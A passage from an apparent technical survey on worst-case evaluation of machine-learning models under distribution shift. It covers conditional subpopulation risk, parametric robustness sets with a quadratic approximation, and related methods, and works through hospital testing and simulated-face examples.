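Letting a whole set of attributes shift can still mix changes that an evaluator wants to separate. Suppose the evaluator is concerned that another hospital orders laboratory tests differently for the same kinds of patients. If age and test orders can both shift, the adversary may simply select older patients. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria let the distribution of all the features shift when evaluating a real diagnostic model, and the ages in the worst 60% of the data differed substantially from those in the full data.

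Their solution is to divide the attributes into those that may shift, Z, and those whose distribution stays fixed, which we call S. Only the distribution of Z given S changes. The weights must therefore average to 1 within each value of S, so the adversary solves a separate problem for each value. The worst case is the average of the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu(Z,S)\,\big|\,S\big)\Big], \qquad \mu(Z,S)=\mathbb{E}_P[L\mid Z,S].$$

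Suppose that half the patients are young and half are old, and that doctors test 20% of each group. The error rates are 0.10 and 0.05 for young patients with and without a test, and 0.50 and 0.30 for old patients. The overall error rate is 0.20. If age and testing can both shift, the worst fifth of the data contains only old patients and has an error rate of 0.40. If the age distribution stays fixed, the worst case takes the tested fifth of each age group, and the error rate is (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30. Every patient in this worst case has been tested. Thams and colleagues object that conditional shifts of this kind can be implausible even at moderate levels.

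Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the approach on a sepsis model trained on data from one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular test for 11% of emergency patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23%. Using 10,000 held-out patients from the first hospital, they let test orders shift and kept the distribution of demographics and disease status fixed. The estimated worst case reached a 23% ordering rate at α = 0.39. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the worst-case accuracy at that α, well within the 95% confidence interval.

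This is a more direct check than the satellite experiment because it compares the estimate with an observed accuracy. But the researchers used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose α, and an evaluator wouldn't normally know that rate before deployment. The worst case is also only a bound, so the close match suggests that this hospital differed from the first in a nearly worst-case way. Another hospital with the same ordering rate could have higher accuracy.

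In the worst subpopulations, the link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened as α fell, so Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. Doubling the test-ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

Subbaswamy and colleagues use an estimator that closely resembles that of Li and colleagues. They estimate the threshold η on one part of the data and insert it into the formula on another, while Li and colleagues minimise over η on the part set aside. Li and colleagues argue that the Subbaswamy estimator isn't properly debiased because the inserted threshold needs a correction of its own. They also say that the published proof wrongly relies on a theorem about optimisation problems.

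They may be right about the proof, but the estimator doesn't seem to need the extra correction. As with ordinary CVaR, the formula's derivative with respect to η is zero at the correct threshold if there are no ties. The correction for the regression averages to zero at the true conditional risk, whatever the threshold, so it doesn't change this derivative. A small error in η therefore has only a second-order effect, and the same calculation works within each value of S. Ties break this argument, and they are common when the attributes have only a few values. For such attributes, Subbaswamy and colleagues add a little random noise to the predicted risks before estimating the threshold, which introduces a small bias.

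### Choosing and recording the attributes

All these methods need the attributes in the validation data, which often lacks them. As Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong point out, lenders in the United States may not ask loan applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination law. Using all the inputs as Z covers an unrecorded group to the extent that its members have different inputs, but not a group whose outcomes differ from those of other people with the same inputs.

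Choosing Z again raises the question of how large to make the uncertainty set. If the evaluator leaves out the hospital, classifier B can look as safe as classifier A. If Z contains nearly everything, the adversary can again shift almost any attribute, and the conditional risk becomes harder to estimate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even their measure may be overly conservative when Z has a natural geometry, since the worst subpopulation can combine scattered values of Z that would not occur together in any real deployment.

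The assumption that everything else stays the same given Z is harder to check, because the validation data come only from P. It fails if the second hospital defines the disease differently or if its patients have an illness that the first hospital rarely sees. In the replicated psychology experiments discussed earlier, adjusting for recorded attributes was not enough. The error rate of 0.45 on the worst fifth is therefore an upper bound only when the change is in the patients' attributes, and the error rate in deployment can be higher if the relation between those attributes and the model's errors changes too.

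## Letting named mechanisms shift by a bounded amount

Even when the evaluator chooses which attributes may shift, the adversary can shift them in any way that the cap or radius allows. Thams and colleagues also restrict the form of the change. The evaluator names the mechanisms that deployment might alter, such as how doctors decide whom to test, describes the change with a few parameters, and bounds those parameters. Everything else stays as it was in training. Thams and colleagues call the result a parametric robustness set.

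### Describing the shift

Their simplest example is a simulated hospital where half the patients have a disease. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The results are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. A model predicts the disease from whether doctors ordered a test and from the result, if there is one. It is 75% accurate and relies heavily on whether a test was ordered. Without a test it always predicts "healthy", and with one it predicts "sick" unless the result is below about −1.

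Let Y be the disease, O the test order and R the result. The joint distribution factors into three mechanisms:

$$P(Y, O, R) = P(Y)\;P(O \mid Y)\;P(R \mid O, Y).$$

An evaluator worried about shifts in testing policy lets only P(O | Y) vary. Such a shift changes what a test order implies about the disease, so it falls outside any set in which only the distribution of the model's inputs can change.

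In general, the evaluator picks some variables V, each with a distribution that depends on other variables Z. (In the previous section, Z stood for the attributes that shift.) If V is binary, its log-odds given Z are some function η(Z), and the shifted mechanism is

$$P_\delta(V = 1 \mid Z) = \sigma\big(\eta(Z) + s(Z;\delta)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The shift function s determines what kind of change is possible, and its parameters δ determine how large the change is. When δ = 0, nothing shifts. In the hospital example, s = δ₀ changes the log-odds of being tested by the same amount for every patient, while s = δ₀ + δ₁Y lets the log-odds for sick patients change by a different amount.

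The same construction works for any variable whose distribution given Z belongs to an exponential family, with the family's natural parameters in place of the log-odds. Binary and categorical variables always meet this condition, but a continuous variable requires an assumption, such as that age is normally distributed given Z. The mechanisms that stay fixed need no model, which helps when one of them generates an image from a list of attributes.

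Measuring shifts in log-odds makes changes in rare and common events more comparable. Adding ten percentage points to a probability of 60% is a modest change, but adding them to 0.01% makes the event about a thousand times as common. The log-odds shift that takes 60% to 70% takes 0.01% only to about 0.016%. When the same shift δ₀ applies to all of a binary variable's log-odds, each value of δ₀ corresponds to exactly one overall rate. A domain expert can therefore say that testing might fall from 50% to 30% of patients, and the evaluator can convert this to δ₀ = −1.05.

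The method accepts any factorisation, but a poorly chosen one produces shifts that could not happen. Suppose doctors order tests partly on the basis of age. If the evaluator changes the test-ordering distribution P(O | Y) and keeps the distribution of age given O and Y fixed, the patients' age distribution changes too, which a new testing policy could not cause. To avoid this, the evaluator needs to know which variables influence which.

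### The loss under one shift

For a given δ, the likelihood ratio contains only the mechanisms that change, because the others cancel:

$$w_\delta = \prod_i \frac{P_\delta(V_i \mid Z_i)}{P(V_i \mid Z_i)}.$$

At δ₀ = −1.05, doctors test 49% of the sick patients and 11% of the healthy ones. Sick patients get weight 0.67 if tested and 1.91 if not, and healthy patients get 0.42 and 1.21. Reweighting raises the error rate from 25% to 31%. This method, called importance sampling, needs only the validation losses and a model of P(O | Y).

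Reweighting tends to work well for binary variables, but it can fail for continuous ones. Thams and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to X, where X has a standard normal distribution and its mean shifts by δ. The variance of the reweighted estimate from n examples is

$$\frac{e^{\delta^2}(1+4\delta^2) - \delta^2}{n}.$$

At δ = 3 this is about 300,000/n, because a few examples receive very large weights. Finding the worst δ is also hard, because the reweighted loss can have many local peaks as δ varies, and maximising such functions is NP-hard in general.

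### A quadratic approximation

For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace the loss with its second-order Taylor expansion around the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[L] \approx \mathbb{E}_P[L] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The gradient g and the Hessian H are covariances under P, so estimating them requires no likelihood ratios. To see why, take one binary variable with a common shift δ, and let ε = V − P(V = 1 | Z) be the part of V that Z does not predict. At δ = 0, the derivative of w_δ with respect to δ is ε. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore E_P[Lε], which is an average conditional covariance. The second derivative follows in the same way:

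$$g = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{cov}(L, V \mid Z)\big], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{cov}(L, \varepsilon^2 \mid Z)\big].$$

If two variables V₁ and V₂ shift, H also has the entry cov(L, ε₁ε₂) for their interaction. (The printed theorem uses the residual of one variable twice, but the proof has the correct pair.) To estimate these quantities, the evaluator fits one regression to predict the loss from Z and another to predict V from Z, then averages products of the residuals.

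In the hospital, the model is wrong on every sick patient without a test but on only 7% of those with one. For healthy patients the error rates are 0 without a test and 69% with one. More testing therefore helps the sick and harms the healthy, and the two effects nearly cancel, so g is only −0.024. With H = 0.074, the approximate error rate is 0.252 − 0.024δ₀ + 0.037δ₀². It can be compared with the exact error rate:

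| Common shift δ₀ | Patients who get a test | Exact error rate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| −1.05 | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| −2 | 16% | 39% | 45% |
| −4 | 3% | 48% | 94% |

The approximation is good for the initial decline in testing but useless by the end of it. Thams and colleagues bound its error by ½‖δ‖² times the largest change in the second derivative between the training distribution and the shifted one. This bound depends on how the loss behaves under distributions that the evaluator has not observed, so it is more useful for understanding when the approximation fails than for certifying a particular result. The approximation is exact for shifts of any size in a linear causal model with squared error, provided the shift is in the mean of a variable that has no causes.

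The variance is also much lower than with reweighting. In the normal example, it is (1 + 5δ² + 3.75δ⁴)/n, or about 350/n at δ = 3.

The remaining task is to find the worst shift within a bound b:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le b}\;\; \delta^\top g + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

H usually has some positive eigenvalues, so the problem is not concave, but it is a trust-region problem, which specialised algorithms solve in polynomial time. The solution satisfies (κI − H)δ = g for a multiplier κ that is non-negative and no smaller than the largest eigenvalue of H, so the search over δ largely reduces to a search over κ, a single number. The same algorithms can handle a single quadratic constraint of another shape, which lets the evaluator allow larger shifts in some parameters than in others.

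### Narrowing the set for the simulated hospital

Thams and colleagues use the hospital to show how an evaluator and domain experts might arrive at a bound together. They start with a wide set, look at the worst shift in it, and tighten the set if that shift is unrealistic:

1. With no bound on δ₀ or δ₁, the worst policy tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They report an accuracy of 16% (the exact value is slightly lower, 15.4%).
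2. With δ₁ between −1 and 1, the policies for sick and healthy patients cannot diverge so far. The worst case is now that nobody gets a test. The model then calls everyone healthy, so its accuracy is 50%.
3. With δ₁ = 0 and a common shift δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05, the worst policy cuts testing from 50% to 30% of patients, and accuracy is 69%.

The last shift has a KL divergence of about 0.103 nats from the training distribution. The worst-case accuracy over the smallest KL ball containing it is about 54%. The difference between 69% and 54% comes entirely from restricting the direction of the shift.

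Conditional subpopulations, with Y held fixed and test orders free to shift, handle this example badly. The worst cases are:

| Level α | Sick patients who get a test | Healthy patients who get a test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 34% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 15% |

At α = 0.5, doctors in the worst-case subpopulation already test healthy patients more often than sick ones. Once α falls to 0.27, there are enough tested healthy patients and untested sick patients to fill the whole subpopulation, so the worst case is the absurd policy from the first step, in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues write the size of the subpopulation as 1 − α, and their derivation gives the condition 1 − α < 0.27. One sentence in their appendix mistakenly gives it as α < 0.27, which would apply to subpopulations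 larger than 73%.

A mild level such as α = 0.8 gives a fairly plausible result here, so subpopulations are not always too pessimistic. But the evaluator can adjust only α, and at any value the worst case moves the two groups in opposite directions, so no α represents a hospital that tests everyone less.

Each tightening in the iterative procedure can only improve the worst-case accuracy, and Thams and colleagues suggest showing experts the accuracy along with the shift. Experts who want the model approved might therefore dismiss a shift because the accuracy is low. A reviewer could guard against this by revealing the accuracy only after the experts have judged the testing rates.

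The bound can also decide which model looks safer. In a version of the example that includes age, Thams and colleagues compare the full model with one that predicts disease from age alone. Testing policy does not affect the age-only model's loss, so that model does better if testing collapses. If the log-odds of a test change by at most 1.5 in either direction, the full model has the lower worst-case loss. An evaluator who insists on protection against every conceivable policy would therefore reject the full model, even though it is better under every policy within that range.

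### An experiment with simulated faces

To test the method on a larger problem, Thams and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. They trained an image generator on it so they could produce faces with any mix of attributes and measure the true accuracy under each shift. The fixed model was a ResNet-50 that classified the faces as male or female from the image alone.

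Eight attributes could shift, including baldness, glasses and lipstick. Each had a separate log-odds parameter for every combination of the attributes that influence it, for a total of 31 parameters. The bound applied to the length of the vector δ. With a bound of 2, all 31 log-odds can move by about 0.36 each, which would take a probability of 50% to 59%, or a single one can move by 2, which would take a probability of 50% to 88%.

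They drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each. On each one they searched for the worst shift twice, once with the quadratic approximation and once by maximising the reweighted loss with a standard optimiser. The model's accuracy on the original distribution was 0.912. The table gives the average accuracies under the shifts that the two searches found:

| Bound on δ | True accuracy, quadratic search | Quadratic estimate | Reweighted estimate of the same shift | True accuracy, reweighted search | Reweighted estimate |
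|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.830 | 0.670 |
| 6 | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.463 |
| 8 | 0.681 | 0.601 | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.466 | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.130 |

At a bound of 2, the quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96% of the validation sets and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the other method. The shift it found was also more harmful than any of 400 random shifts of the same length.

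With 31 parameters and 1,000 images, a search that uses reweighting can find a δ that puts large weights on a few misclassified images, so the estimated accuracy is very low even though the true accuracy is not. Using reweighting only to evaluate a shift that the quadratic search had already chosen avoided most of this problem, and the estimate stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the true accuracy at every bound. An evaluator should therefore use the quadratic approximation to find the shift and reweighting to estimate its effect.

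Neither search is guaranteed to find the worst shift. At a bound of 8, the quadratic search lowered the accuracy to 0.681, but the reweighted search found shifts with an average accuracy of 0.670. The error rate under any particular shift is only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, whereas the dual formulas for divergence balls give upper bounds.

The worst shift also points to specific weaknesses in the model, which evidently uses baldness and lipstick as cues. In a typical run at a bound of 2, the share of older women who are bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, the share of young men who are bald fell from 38% to 21%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92% to 87%.

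The model's original error rate is 0.088. At α = 0.2, this gives an unrestricted CVaR of 0.44 and an EVaR of about 0.84, and both equal 1 once α falls to 0.088. With a bound of 2, the parametric worst case is an error rate of about 0.126, which equals the CVaR at α ≈ 0.70. However, the experiment contains no real deployment to calibrate either the bound or α, so a bound of 2 is no better justified than α = 0.2. The experiment also fixes how attributes turn into images, so the method's central assumption holds by construction.

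### Taking the bound from observed variation

One way to justify the bound is to measure how much the mechanisms already vary. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, do this for policies, or rules that choose an action for each person. They model each uncertain variable as the sum of its causes' contributions and noise. They fit this model separately to parts of the data, such as individual cities, and let each coefficient range between its lowest and highest fitted values. An optimiser then searches these ranges for the worst outcome.

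They compared this with KL balls on synthetic data and on a Michigan field experiment in which researchers sent people letters encouraging them to vote. For the voting data, the target was the lowest average outcome among the test cities. On both datasets, the structural equations came closer to the true worst case than the KL balls did. The two approaches gave more similar results when the mechanisms varied little, as one would expect if a small ball has less room for implausible shifts.

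Avery and colleagues also ran the quadratic approximation of Thams and colleagues. They could apply it only to the random policy that had collected the data, because evaluating a new policy would require listing every possible treatment for every combination of its causes. They report that their own method performed slightly better on that policy. This is weak evidence against the approximation, because the main synthetic data came from linear equations of the kind their method assumes, and they sorted the continuous variables into six bins before applying the approximation. Their own estimates became more variable when they deliberately put wrong causal links into the graph, which is a risk for any method that relies on naming the mechanisms correctly.

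An evaluator can also avoid the search by choosing a few shifts in advance. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), a stress test for models of physiological data, reweights held-out records so that only the association between the correct answer and the record's source changes. The overall frequency of each answer and each source stays fixed. One version keeps the association from training, another removes it, and a third reverses it. In the simulated hospital, the corresponding policies would each test half of all patients, and the model's accuracy would be 75%, 56% and 37%. These results are easy to explain, but they cover only the shifts that the evaluator thought to include.

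*PhysioTRACE* also subtracts the drop in a control classifier's performance under the same reweighting, so a shift that makes the task harder for both classifiers counts for less. Thams and colleagues' worst-case loss does not include this adjustment.

### Shifts outside the set

Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss can be "overly optimistic and misleading" if the set leaves out an important change. In the hospital example, the set that allows a common change in testing gives a worst-case accuracy of 69%. If the new hospital also has more sick patients, say 80% instead of 50%, accuracy at the lower testing rates is only 55%. The method allows several mechanisms to change at once, so the evaluator could have included this change by letting P(Y) shift too. A KL ball of moderate radius would have covered the fall in accuracy.

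The validation data must record both the variables that shift and the variables that influence them. In the CelebA experiment, the evaluator can change how many people wear glasses but not how the camera renders a face with glasses. Like any reweighting, the method also cannot introduce something that never happens in training. For example, if the training hospital never tests healthy patients, the method cannot model a hospital that does.

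*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear causal models when deployment may shift in a direction in which the training environments never differed. Several causal models then fit the training data equally well but imply different worst-case losses, and more data from the same environments would not settle which model is right. The paper takes the highest of these losses, assuming a limit on the size of the causal coefficients. The ambiguity disappears if the shifts stay within the directions already seen. A bound on δ is therefore not always enough to determine the worst case, even when the evaluator has named the right kind of shift.

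The worst shift also depends on what the evaluator measures. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) studies models that help allocate a scarce resource, where one person's outcome depends on who else needs it. On real data, the worst shift by one measure often differed considerably from the worst shift by another. If a hospital uses predicted risk to assign its last few beds, the testing policy that most reduces accuracy may not be the one that gives the most beds to the wrong patients. An average of per-patient losses cannot represent this competition for beds, so the evaluator would have to score whole groups of patients.
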